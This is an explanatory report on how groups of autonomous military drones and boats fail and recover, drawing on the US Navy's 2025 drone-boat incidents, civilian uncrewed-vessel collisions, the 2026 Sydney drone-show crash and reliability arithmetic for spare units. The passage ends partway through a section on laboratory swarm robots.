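# Coordination failures and recovery in groups of autonomous naval and military systems

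## What is an autonomous military group, and when has its coordination failed?

An autonomous military group consists of several uncrewed boats, aircraft or ground vehicles that use software to divide a shared task among themselves and adjust the division as they go. No one steers the vehicles individually. A swarm is an autonomous group that has no permanent leader and whose members act mainly on what they sense nearby and on messages from neighbours.

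Armed forces want such groups largely to reduce the number of operators they need. Each remotely controlled vehicle needs its own pilot or driver, so a hundred vehicles need about a hundred operators. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, expected remote control to give way to human command at the mission level, with one person in charge of several vehicles at once. Timothy Chung, who managed a swarm programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Steinquest (2021), in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, that he did not want 100 to 250 soldiers "running around with joysticks in their hands".

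To achieve this saving, the vehicles have to depend on each other, so a group can go wrong in ways that a single vehicle cannot. An invented example can help distinguish these failures. Three drone boats, A, B and C, search for a drifting mine off a harbour, each covering one of three lanes.

### Three ways to organise a group

With a central controller, a computer on shore or aboard a larger ship collects reports from all three boats, works out how best to divide the water and sends each boat its orders. If B sinks, the controller detects that its reports have stopped and splits its lane between A and C. It can do this well because it has information about the whole group. If only the radio link to B fails, B is still afloat but gets no new orders. What it does next depends on its fallback behaviour, which is what it was programmed to do on losing contact, such as idle, circle or return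 to harbour. The controller cannot tell from silence alone whether a boat has sunk or only lost contact. The worst loss is the controller itself, because all three boats then lose the plan together.

In a group with a leader and followers, boat A carries the plan, and B and C either keep a fixed position relative to A or take tasks from it. The group no longer needs a working link to shore. Losing C only makes the group smaller, but if A is lost, B and C have no plan until one of them takes over, so the software needs a rule for choosing the next leader. Such a rule is dangerous when a radio is bad, because if B loses contact with A and takes over while A is still running, C may receive orders from two leaders. Followers also repeat the leader's mistakes, so if A drifts off course, the whole formation does too.

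The remaining option is to do without a leader. Every boat follows the same few local rules, such as keeping 200 metres from its neighbours, taking the nearest unsearched patch, and telling the others what it has searched or is about to search. If B disappears, A and C find its patches unsearched and gradually take them over, so losing any one boat does not stop the search. A broken link causes less obvious damage, because A and C keep working from maps that no longer agree. They may search the same patch twice or miss a strip that each has left to the other. Because no boat has the full picture, the group also tends to be less efficient and harder for an operator to predict.

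In an essay for War on the Rocks, Scharre arranges command models from centralised to decentralised and asks how to balance the competing aims of optimality, predictability, speed and robustness to disruption. The Pentagon has recently leaned towards decentralised models. Its solicitation for Swarm Forge, a 2026 drone-swarm programme, calls for decentralised control to avoid single points of failure, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026).

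Leaderless groups can still depend heavily on radio communication. When the Department of Defense announced a test of 103 small Perdix drones, its project director said the group had no leader because every drone communicated with every other drone. If that is literally true, there were 103 × 102 ÷ 2 = 5,253 communicating pairs, whereas a central controller would need 103 links. The three boats have only three pairs. If members communicate only with near neighbours, the group needs far fewer links, but information from its far side takes longer to arrive.

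### The layers of one vehicle

Each boat is a stack of parts, often supplied by different companies. The hull controls (on an aircraft, the airframe controls) are at the bottom and turn an order such as "steer east at 12 knots" into movements of the rudder and throttle. The autonomy software above them turns the mission into such orders. A communications link carries messages to the other members of the group and to shore. An operator at a console at the far end of the link sees what the group is doing and sends instructions back.

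The U.S. Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025) shows how separable these layers have become. For one type of small drone boat, the Navy buys common enclosures for communications and computing equipment. For another, it distinguishes basic navigation autonomy, which gets one boat safely from place to place, from "collaborative multi-agent autonomy", which governs how several boats work together. It also wants standard interfaces so that outside companies can add software. The second type's prototype passed assessments of its seakeeping and its autonomy as a single boat, and the Navy then approved follow-on production in January 2025. The Navy's account mentions no comparable assessment of several boats together before that approval.

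The separation is just as clear on land. Daigle (2026), in *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint*, explains that DARPA's RACER programme for off-road driving set out to produce an autonomy "stack" for any ground vehicle with suitable sensors. Consoles are also becoming separate products. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes software meant to let one operator command a mixed fleet of vehicles not designed to work together. The operator would state an intention by voice, text or touch. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) describes a case where the boundary between layers also divides responsibility. According to unnamed sources, OpenAI's technology would translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions but would have no part in running the swarm or in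 targeting.

Layers matter when investigating a failure because each one can meet its own specification while the boat as a whole does the wrong thing. For example, an operator might press "stop" for boat B. The autonomy software accepts the order and the console shows B as stopped, but the hull controls never receive the order and hold the last throttle setting. Software from different suppliers also had to work together in the US Navy's drone-boat tests of 2025.

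### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe human control by a person's place in the "loop" that runs from sensing to deciding to acting. With a human in the loop, the system stops before a given action and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, also called supervisory control, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can intervene.

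Suppose boat B finds an object that looks like the mine, and B carries a charge to destroy it. If the operator is in the loop, B sends a picture and waits for approval. If the operator is on the loop, B reports that it will fire in thirty seconds unless the operator stops it. If the radio then fails, B will not fire in the first case, but it will in the second unless its designers have made a live link a condition of firing. A radio failure can therefore move a group's operator from "on" the loop to "out of" the loop without anyone having decided that it should.

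The labels fit single functions better than whole systems. In October 2026 DARPA sent four ground vehicles to search for targets at Fort Knox, Kentucky. The vehicles moved, detected and tracked by themselves. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* reports, from the Army's account, that a person received each detection as a cropped image and that the system could not fire until that person approved. A human was therefore in the loop for shooting, while the humans in the control room were on the loop for driving. The International Committee of the Red Cross makes a related distinction, according to a summary on the Czech site Centrum.cz. A drone that keeps its position, avoids obstacles or cooperates with others does not necessarily select and attack targets by itself.

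Official language is looser than these definitions. DefenseScoop found that Swarm Forge's "human-in-the-loop" requirements combine "minimal operator intervention" with "meaningful human command", two phrases that are in tension. The Pentagon's standing policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgement". A Defense One commentary, *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), overstates the difficulty when it calls human-in-the-loop oversight of thousands of systems at once a mathematical impossibility. If 1,000 drones each sent one request every ten minutes, and a person needed ten seconds to judge it, the requests would keep about seventeen people fully busy. That staffing is possible, but it reduces the saving that made the group attractive, and ten seconds may be too short for a sound judgement.

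### Fault, common-cause failure and coordination failure

A fault is a defect in one member. For example, boat B's compass may read twenty degrees off, so B wanders out of its lane, or B's motor may die. Either way, the group loses up to a third of its search.

In a common-cause failure, one shared source makes many members of the group fail at once. If three boats all rely on satellite navigation and someone jams the signal, they all lose their position in the same minute. A software update with a wrong setting can also make all three fail together. This can look like three separate faults on the operator's screen, but a fourth boat of the same type would not have helped, because it would have failed for the same reason.

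In a coordination failure, the harm arises from how the members interact, whether or not any of them is broken. Suppose B's motor fails and it goes home, and A and C both have room to take over its lane. Each announces a claim to the lane, but each also follows a rule to give way when another boat has claimed the same water. The two announcements cross, so both boats withdraw, detect that the lane is still free, and claim it again. A and C work properly and follow their instructions exactly, but neither searches the lane, and the mine drifts through it. Designers can prevent this particular failure with a tie-breaking rule, such as letting the boat with the lower number keep its claim.

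The three kinds of failure differ in whether replacing boats would fix them. Replacing B with a sound boat of the same type would remove a fault in B. A common-cause failure would remain even if all three boats were replaced, because the jammer would still be there or the new boats would carry the same bad setting. Even with three flawless boats, A and C would still give way to each other indefinitely the next time a boat dropped out. Only a change to the rules, or to the messages and their timing, would help.

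Real incidents mix the three. B's bad compass is a fault, but if B broadcasts its false position and A and C shift to make room for it, all three boats end up in the wrong place. The lost satellite signal is a common cause, but whether the boats then stop safely or run into each other depends on coordination. A group can also lose a member without its coordination failing. If B sinks and A and C finish its lane an hour late, the coordination has worked. Because this judgment depends on what the group was supposed to achieve, testers have to state the task and how much delay or loss is tolerable before they can interpret a test.

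### What exists

One of the two best-known American demonstrations took place in October 2016, when three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The Department of Defense credited the drones with collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing", which means that the remaining drones rearrange themselves when one leaves the group, without restoring the lost drone. A person still chose the mission, and according to FlightGlobal the operator could predict how the swarm would behave. The announcement is evidence that the behaviour occurred, but it is poor evidence of reliability because it gives no count of drones that failed or fell out of the formation.

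DARPA's OFFSET programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and held six field experiments with air and ground robots for infantry in towns. The last was at Fort Campbell in November 2021. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports a total of more than 300 platforms across two contractors' test fleets, with simulated robots working alongside the physical ones. Steinquest, writing for the Army, reports that over 100 robots were deployed to map the site and find a target. Neither account gives the number of robots that moved as a single group at one time.

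The Pentagon announced its Replicator initiative in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones, and dissolved it in late 2025 into a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. A Defense One commentary blames Replicator's difficulties on technical problems, cost and slow manufacturing, and adds that the initiative never acquired software able to command and coordinate large swarms of different drones. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the new group's budget request for the next fiscal year was $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million. Only about $1 billion of that was in the base budget, and the rest depended on a separate and uncertain vote in Congress.

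In the summer of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth placed the group under a single office for nearly all uncrewed systems. Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) reports that the office's remit includes small drones, boats, ground robots and swarming software, but not the Navy's medium-sized drone vessel. The office can stop any of its systems from reaching the field. The article also reports, citing Congress's auditors, that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 civilian posts to 30, and that the testing office was monitoring 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track route.

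Swarm Forge is the programme most directly about coordination. In *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) conceded that the United States lacks both the inventory and the doctrine for massed, coordinated, low-cost robots. It asked companies to fly at least four aircraft at a time with poor communications, using command and autonomy software from more than one vendor. That is far fewer than the 103 aircraft flown in 2016, but mixing vendors makes the task harder. The office aims to have tested packages ready for military units within 90 days. Jamison's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (2026), published before the event, reported that the office had chosen 25 companies from 133 submissions to take part at Camp Blanding, Florida, in June. No public results appear to have followed.

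Other demonstrations in 2026 were small, and people did much of the coordinating. At Camp Blanding in January, officials staged what they called the first drone-swarm strike with live munitions on American soil, against inflatable tanks. At Fort Knox, the lead vehicle spotted a possible target halfway up a hill and stopped for instructions while two others came forward to cover it. A simulated rocket then hit a target about 275 metres away. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* stresses that a human had to approve any engagement. On a Maryland farm, the software company Auterion flew five quadcopters into a tank, with chalk in place of explosive. The Russian-language outlet RTVI, relaying Bloomberg, notes that the operator picked the tank and gave each drone its own section to hit. The drones steered themselves, but to be a fully autonomous group they would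 also have had to divide the task themselves.

Deliveries are outpacing such evidence. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the new office sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 surface and underwater vessels to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, during 2026. A dedicated Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start work by October 2027. The delivery figures don't show whether these systems operate as groups, because a force can operate each one separately.

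Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that drones with the company's technology have carried out about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that versions with onboard automatic target recognition have struck hundreds of times. Both figures need to be treated with care because they come from the seller. RTVI's summary does not say how many of the strikes, if any, involved several drones dividing the work among themselves.

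## What went wrong when the US Navy tested groups of drone boats?

In 2025 the US Navy tested groups of small drone boats off California, partly for the Replicator initiative, and three of these tests went wrong. In May more than a dozen boats stopped responding during a launch, and crews had to tow them to shore. In June a boat under tow began to drive itself and capsized the vessel towing it. In July a moving boat ran over one that had stalled. The Navy has published little about these incidents, so the evidence is mostly press reports, a passage in a book and one short official statement.

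The accounts describe two makes of boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) and the Corsair, which is made by a rival company, Saronic. The GARC is 16 feet (about 5 metres) long. Its builder, BlackSea Technologies of Baltimore, says it can travel 700 nautical miles at 22 knots, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). L3Harris Technologies, a long-established defence contractor, and Anduril, a much younger one, had each written autonomy software for the GARC, so two GARCs with identical hulls could be running different programs.

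### May: more than a dozen boats idle

The Wall Street Journal reported on 27 November 2025 that the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats in May when "the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled", as quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same report, puts the number that idled at over a dozen. Most likely, the Navy meant to launch 30 boats and those running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, stopped.

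Neither account specifies whether the boats rejected an operator's order, a position reading, a message from another boat or some other input. Software commonly rejects an input that fails a check, such as one in the wrong format or from an unknown sender. Idling is a common fallback when this happens and is reasonable for one boat in open water, but the Journal described the more than a dozen idle boats as a potential hazard to the other vessels in the exercise. Military personnel worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at 9 a.m. The boats apparently could not return on their own, so the recovery work grew with their number.

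The event looks like a common-cause failure, because separate defects would be unlikely to stop so many boats during one launch, and all of those that idled reportedly ran the same software. The sailors who wrote the follow-up report also called for a correction to the software's settings, which every boat may have shared. Nothing published suggests that the boats interfered with one another, and the group never got far enough to coordinate, so there is no evidence of a coordination failure in the strict sense.

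The strongest evidence is that follow-up report, which the Journal saw. Such reports are routine, but this one was unusual in its language. Four sailors warned of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations, and contracting performer misguidances", and named Anduril as the contractor. They wrote that without an immediate correction and a check of the software configuration there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". The complaint about "misguidances" concerns people as much as software, because the sailors believed that company representatives had given the military wrong guidance.

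The Navy replied that it had handled the exercise safely. This doesn't contradict the sailors' warning, because a crew can clear up after a failure without injury even if the same configuration could kill someone on another night. But the warning is a prediction by people who had just spent a night towing boats, and no published engineering analysis supports or refutes it.

Anduril answered the critical press coverage of its products as a whole. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company accused its critics of habitually choosing facts selectively and turning anomalies "into cautionary tales". It described its development as constant testing, conceded that "we do fail … a lot", and said that the reported incidents were a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year. This is a fair response to critics who count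 failures without counting tests, but a weaker one to the sailors' complaint about whether anyone had vetted the configuration before putting so many boats in the water. A company can find such an error by testing one boat, or a few tied to a pier, before a night test at sea.

All of this comes from one newspaper's reporting. The Daily Upside adds a number but doesn't independently confirm the account, and no one has published exactly what was wrong with the configuration.

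### June: a boat under tow starts to drive itself

A spokesperson for Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR), which handles the Navy's networks and information systems, said the capsizing happened at about 3:28 p.m. on 23 June at the Channel Islands Harbor Marina. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes NAVWAR's preliminary finding that the drone "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The drone accelerated past the support boat that was towing it out of the harbour and capsized it. The spokesperson did not answer a question about whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction, and declined to confirm that the drone was a GARC.

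Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) that supplies much of the missing detail. Replicator was testing GARCs that day, some with L3Harris software and others with Anduril software. Support vessels towed the drones towards the sea with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off, because the safety plan allowed autonomy only well away from shore. One of the L3Harris boats then lurched forward. Its autonomy mode had come on, which required it to keep 80 metres away from every other object.

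The drone sped off with the towline still attached. It alternately accelerated and slowed, then began crossing in front of the towboat in half-circles. The towboat's captain could not take control of the drone, and its movements capsized his boat and threw him into the water. The drone then turned back and drove at speed towards the overturned towboat. Manson says it remains unclear why.

According to Manson, a safety investigation found that the sequence began when an operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that remotely disabled the lock keeping the drone out of autonomy mode. This fits NAVWAR's "inadvertent command" and answers the question NAVWAR left open. It doesn't explain why the drone then entered autonomy mode, since disabling the lock should merely have allowed the change. Manson writes only that the mode had "somehow turned on". Either the software already held a request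 for autonomy mode, which took effect once the lock was disabled, or a second message followed.

No published account explains why an 80-metre rule should produce such violent behaviour, but the towline may have been too short for the drone to follow the rule. This is an inference that no investigator has confirmed. The rule required the drone to stay at least 80 metres from the towboat, which it could not do while attached to a shorter line. A captain in a marina would normally keep the line much shorter than that, since 80 metres is about sixteen times the length of a GARC.

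Software that steers away from nearby objects would then keep driving the drone without ever gaining the distance it needs. Once the towline is tight, the drone cannot go further out, but it can still swing sideways in an arc around the towboat, which matches the half-circles that Manson describes. A strong sideways pull on a towline can roll a small vessel over, which tug crews call girting.

The marina made the rule even harder to obey. A circle with a radius of 80 metres covers about two hectares of water, and docks, moored boats and the other towboats would probably have been inside it even if the line had snapped. They might also explain why the drone turned back, since moving away from a dock on one side can mean moving towards a boat on the other. This explanation is more speculative than the argument about the towline.

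The rule makes sense in open water. The tow was safe only while the lock kept the rule switched off in places where a boat could not follow it, and one mistaken message removed that protection. The drone's software apparently had no input indicating that it was under tow. Strictly, this was not a coordination failure, because the towboat had a crew and was not part of an autonomous group. It closely resembles one, though, because the harm came from how the two vessels were connected, and nothing published shows that any part of the drone was broken.

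A captain towing another GARC steered his vessel between the man in the water and the approaching drone, while a third towboat pulled the man out. Manson says the whole episode lasted three minutes. NAVWAR instead said that emergency responders recovered him, and DefenseScoop's sources described urgent calls to the Coast Guard and the harbour patrol. The accounts may describe different stages of the same rescue. Each says either that he had no serious injury or that he declined medical attention, but none explains how the drone stopped.

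The Navy halted the activity for a safety stand-down and said it was adding procedures. Manson reports that the drone boats then received a physical button that blocks such accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. Rival companies also agreed to share safety lessons. The button addresses the error on the dock. The display would let a towing captain see that a drone had changed mode, but neither addition would have given the captain a way to stop the drone.

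In a statement that Manson reports, L3Harris said that the operator at fault was not one of its employees. It also defended its software as proven at running vehicles and equipment from different makers. The statement about the operator may settle who made the mistake, but not why a single mistaken message could unlock a boat attached to another vessel. That depends on the design of the controls and the test procedure.

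### July: one drone boat runs over another

The July collision happened during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's leading drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials worked on what they believed was a software glitch, another hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters first reported the collision in August 2025, and TRT World carried its full report.

This is the best-documented moment of the three events because it was caught on video. Reuters verified the footage with two sources, matched the landscape in it, and identified one boat from the marking GARC-096. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a grey boat adrift and a black one approaching from starboard at high speed. The black boat hit a wave, rose out of the water, passed over the grey boat's foredeck and seemed to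 continue on its course. The Maritime Executive judged from their shapes that the drifting boat was a Corsair and the moving one a GARC.

The cause of the collision is unclear. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the June and July incidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. Reuters had no other source for this explanation, and the person did not say publicly which error occurred in which incident. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

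The autonomy software sends orders to the hull controls through this interface and receives reports of the boat's actual heading, speed and engine state. If an order is lost, the boat may hold its last course. If a report is lost, the software may keep planning as if the boat were under power after its engine has stopped.

In a mixed group, information about a stall has to pass through more systems. The stalled boat's onboard system has to register the stall and report it to that boat's autonomy software. A message then has to reach the moving boat's autonomy software, which has to order its own onboard system to turn. A failure at any of these steps could cause the same collision. The moving boat might also have avoided the crash by detecting the stalled boat with its own sensors. Either it had no working collision avoidance at that moment, the collision avoidance acted too late, or the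 boat did not carry out the order in time. The video does not show which explanation is correct, and Reuters did not establish whether software or a person was steering.

A person probably had little time to correct the error. At 22 knots a boat covers about 11 metres a second, so it would cross the 80-metre gap required by June's separation rule in about seven seconds. Officials were also busy with the stalled boat. No account mentions an order for the other boats to stop during that work, though one may have gone unreported.

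The July event comes closest of the three to a coordination failure between autonomous boats. The stall itself was a fault, but a well-coordinated group would have steered around the stalled boat. Classifying the event more firmly would require the message logs from both boats.

After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The pause followed two incidents, and L3Harris was one of the companies whose software controlled boats in the tests, so the pause does not show that its software was controlling the boat that crashed. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract, but Toby Magsig, who oversees its autonomy products, said the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its software.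 The DIU declined to comment.

### What the Navy changed, and where the boats stood in 2026

The Navy does not appear to have published a fuller report on any of the three events. Its organisational changes are poor evidence about what caused them, because several of the changes began earlier. Reuters reported that the office buying small drone boats was under review after a series of setbacks. The Navy had already dismissed the office's head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, in May, after the Navy's inspector general upheld a complaint against him.

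The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had also finished a classified study of the Navy's uncrewed programmes in March 2025, before the first of the events. According to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*, the study found that technologies needed by every kind of uncrewed vehicle had too few resources and no part of the Navy dedicated to them. Software that has to work across several makes of boat seems to be one of these technologies. In late 2025 the Navy moved about 200 projects from 25 offices into one organisation for robotic and autonomous systems.

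By Manson's account, the people running Replicator in mid-2025 were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat or sending one into scenarios where it had to coordinate with other vehicles. About a year later, on 17 July 2026, a naval unit drove a GARC carrying an explosive warhead into the side of the former assault ship USS *Peleliu* off Hawaii, in the type's first live-fire exercise. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that the warhead left a large hole at the waterline and that a second GARC filmed the strike. Several days earlier, US Central Command had used three Corsairs against a naval maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran, in what Military Times calls the first American combat use of sea drones.

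These events show that the boats can reach a target and carry a weapon, but they provide much less evidence about whether the interface problems of 2025 have been resolved. Military Times notes that operators can control GARCs singly or as a swarm, but in the *Peleliu* exercise one boat struck and another filmed, which needs little coordination. Three Corsairs were used in one attack, but that does not show that they divided the task among themselves. "We are at the beginning," Lieutenant Sarah Weinstein, who commands the GARC unit, told The Wall Street Journal in June 2026.

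### Collisions with civilian boats

Civilian accidents are useful to study because their investigators publish findings. The US Coast Guard examined a collision in which the autonomous vessel *Vicar 602* struck a rowing scull, a narrow and lightly built racing boat. Only one autonomous vessel took part, so the case provides no evidence about how members of a group coordinate, but it is relevant to how testers handle modes. *Vicar 602* was in test mode and moving among other water users with its collision avoidance disabled, though they would reasonably have expected it to be on. In the marina in June 2025, by contrast, a function was on when the people nearby thought it was off.

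The Coast Guard recommends that companies testing autonomous vessels contact the officer in charge of the port at the start of a project, according to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*. They should submit a written plan covering the vessel's capabilities, the test area, the schedule and the measures to reduce risk, and notify the Coast Guard before and after each test. They should also report any departure from the plan immediately and explain how they will manage the danger, especially if they have switched off collision avoidance. These steps would help a port keep traffic clear of a test area, but a rower already on the water would still be unable to tell which mode an approaching vessel was in.

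A collision on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024 shows the danger of stopping a drone boat on open water. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* describes the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation. A 16-foot research drone, the same length as a GARC, was holding its position about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. Its remote pilot was working from home, with the boat's navigation cameras switched off. A 45-foot pleasure boat hit the drone at about 20 knots, destroying it and throwing the pleasure boat's driver to the deck.

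The drone stood only a foot above the water, in three-foot waves, and its fibreglass hull probably reflected little radar. The investigators concluded that the driver could not easily have seen it and that the drone's operators had not monitored it adequately while it held position. Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, reported on 27 October 2026 that the board wants the Coast Guard to set national standards for how visible uncrewed vessels must be and how well they must avoid collisions.

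The boats that idled in May and the boat that stalled in July posed the same problem. A stopped boat can no longer run into anyone, but it becomes a low, hard-to-see obstacle for everyone else. Whether idling is safe depends on the surrounding traffic and on whether anyone is watching the boat.

### The drone show in Sydney

The best recent case of many vehicles failing together is a drone show over Cockle Bay in Sydney, where 89 of about 1,000 illuminated drones came down on the evening of 25 May 2026. The show had a large fleet, a shared radio environment, an automatic fallback behaviour and a team that could command every drone at once. However, it was not an autonomous group as armed forces intend to use them, because drones in such shows normally fly paths planned in advance and don't divide a task among themselves.

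Skymagic, the British company running the show, described the failure in a statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*. It said an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency after take-off made some drones' position estimates less accurate, and those drones began landing automatically. The pilots then sent a stop command that held the fleet still in the air while they assessed the problem. Once they judged the situation stable, they ordered the unaffected drones home, and these landed safely.

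A harbour worker who saw drones drop on the southern side of the bay called what followed a "cascading failure", according to Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay*. Nelson (2026) used the same term in *Earth-Bound*. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when a falling drone knocks down its neighbour. Skymagic instead described a common-cause failure, in which one radio disturbance reached many drones and each responded separately. The two would look much alike from the ground if the disturbance reached the drones at slightly different times.

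The official record so far fits Skymagic's version somewhat better. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2026) classified the accident under the categories of collision with terrain and data link, and listed no collisions between drones. But the investigation was still collecting evidence, so these categories are weak evidence of the cause.

The company's spokesperson told LBC (2026) that 89 drones had landed in the water, but the ATSB lists collisions with both water and ground. Cove reports in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* that six came down on boardwalks and a bridge. The harbour worker said that some fell within metres of people. Skymagic said that no drone crossed the show's safety boundary, and the organisers said that, to their knowledge, none landed outside the exclusion zone. The worker, Skymagic and the organisers could all be right if the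 zone included places where people were working. No one was hurt, and the organisers replaced the remaining drone shows with fireworks.

The landings show how a fallback behaviour chosen for one aircraft can affect a whole fleet. Landing at once is sensible for a drone that can no longer determine its position reliably, because it might otherwise drift into a crowd. Over a harbour, the same behaviour put most of the affected drones in the water. In *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing failures and discuss far less what an aircraft should do after one. They write that an autonomous aircraft has to compare possible landing places by the risk to people, and that the nearest place is not always the safest.

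The clearest difference from the Navy's tests is the stop command. If Skymagic's account is accurate, its pilots could freeze the fleet with one order, and roughly 900 drones survived a disturbance that brought down 89. In June 2025 the towboat captain had no control over a drone boat tied to his vessel. A boat is in one respect easier to stop than an aerial drone, since it floats when its engine is off, but stopping a whole fleet would leave every boat drifting in the way of other traffic. The ATSB expects to finish its report in the last quarter of 2026.

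## Does adding units make a group more reliable?

Supporters of swarms often argue that a swarm survives losses because no single member is essential. Winfield and Nembrini (2005) wrote in *Safety in Numbers* that this tolerance "comes for free", because a group of identical robots contains its own spares and has no central controller to lose. The argument assumes that members fail independently and that a failed member stops affecting the others. Simple arithmetic shows how much the first assumption matters, and experiments with small laboratory robots have tested the second.

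### Spare boats

Engineers describe a group that needs only some of its members as a k-out-of-n system, where n is the number of members and k is the number that the task requires. If each member works with probability p and failures are independent, the probability that at least k members work is:

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, adding the terms from i = k to i = n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i working members out of n. If the task needs every member, the formula reduces to pⁿ, which shrinks as the group grows. If one member is enough, it becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises toward 1 as the group grows.

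Suppose a commander sends 30 boats to search a harbour, the search needs 24, and each boat has a probability of 0.9 of working to the end. The search can then lose up to six boats. There are 593,775 ways to pick the six that fail, and each has a probability of 0.9²⁴ × 0.1⁶, so the probability of losing exactly six is about 4.7%. Adding the probabilities of losing five, four and so on down to none gives a 97.4% probability that at least 24 boats work to the end. Without the six spares, all 24 boats would have to work, and the probability of that is 8%.

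The probability of success depends heavily on p, falling from 97% to 61% if p drops from 0.9 to 0.8 for every boat. Wear can lower p across a whole fleet. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, O'Keeffe (2024) points out that earlier fault studies mostly involved sudden failures in a few robots while the rest worked normally, whereas gradual wear affects all of them at once, though at different rates. It can also be hard to determine k. A planner can count search lanes, but Winfield and Nembrini saw no clear way to determine how many robots a swarm needs when its behaviour arises from interactions between the robots.

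### Failures with a shared source

A common-cause failure, such as a bad software setting, could also stop every boat. The search succeeds only if this does not happen and at least 24 boats avoid separate failures. If the common-cause failure has a 5% chance of happening, the probability of success is 0.95 × 97.4%, or about 92.5%.

| Boats sent | Probability that at least 24 work, independent failures only | Same, with a 5% common-cause failure added |
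|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 27 | 71.8% | 68.2% |
| 30 | 97.4% | 92.5% |
| 35 | 99.99% | 94.99% |

Adding boats cannot raise the last column above 95%. Halving the chance of the common-cause failure to 2.5% would bring the original 30 boats to 95.0%, about the same as giving them unlimited spares. Once a group has a modest reserve, reducing the shared source of failure therefore improves reliability more than adding boats.

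The 5% is an assumption, and a real figure would be hard to measure because an exercise with 30 boats gives only one opportunity to observe a failure of the whole fleet. A navy would need 59 consecutive launches without a common-cause failure to be 95% confident that its probability was below 5%. Still, independence is clearly a poor description of some real events. If the 30 boats in the Navy's May 2025 launch had each had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, 13 or more would have failed about once in 430,000 launches.

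Buying software from two suppliers helps only when the boats still working after one program fails are enough for the task. Suppose 15 boats run one program and 15 run another, and each program has an independent 5% chance of stopping all its boats. A search that needs 24 boats fails if either program fails, so its chance of success drops to 87.9%. If the search needs only 12 boats, the same split raises the chance of success from 95% to 99.2%, because either half can usually finish the job alone.

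Winfield and Nembrini claimed that because a swarm has no central controller, it has no common-mode failure point, meaning no single fault can bring down the whole system. However, their robots were identical and ran the same control program, so any error in that program would have affected all of them. They distinguished random faults, such as broken parts, from systematic ones, which are design errors, and this study covered only random faults. It also left out external disturbances such as radio noise, which Nembrini had investigated elsewhere. Their favourable conclusion about swarms therefore does not cover a bad software setting or a jammed radio link.

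### When a broken robot holds back the rest

Even among random faults, Winfield and Nembrini found one that a swarm tolerated badly. They studied robots that had to travel to a beacon and surround it. Each robot regularly broadcast its own identity and those of its neighbours. When a robot lost contact with a neighbour, it turned round if few of its other neighbours were still in contact with that one. These radio links kept the swarm together without any robot needing to know its position.

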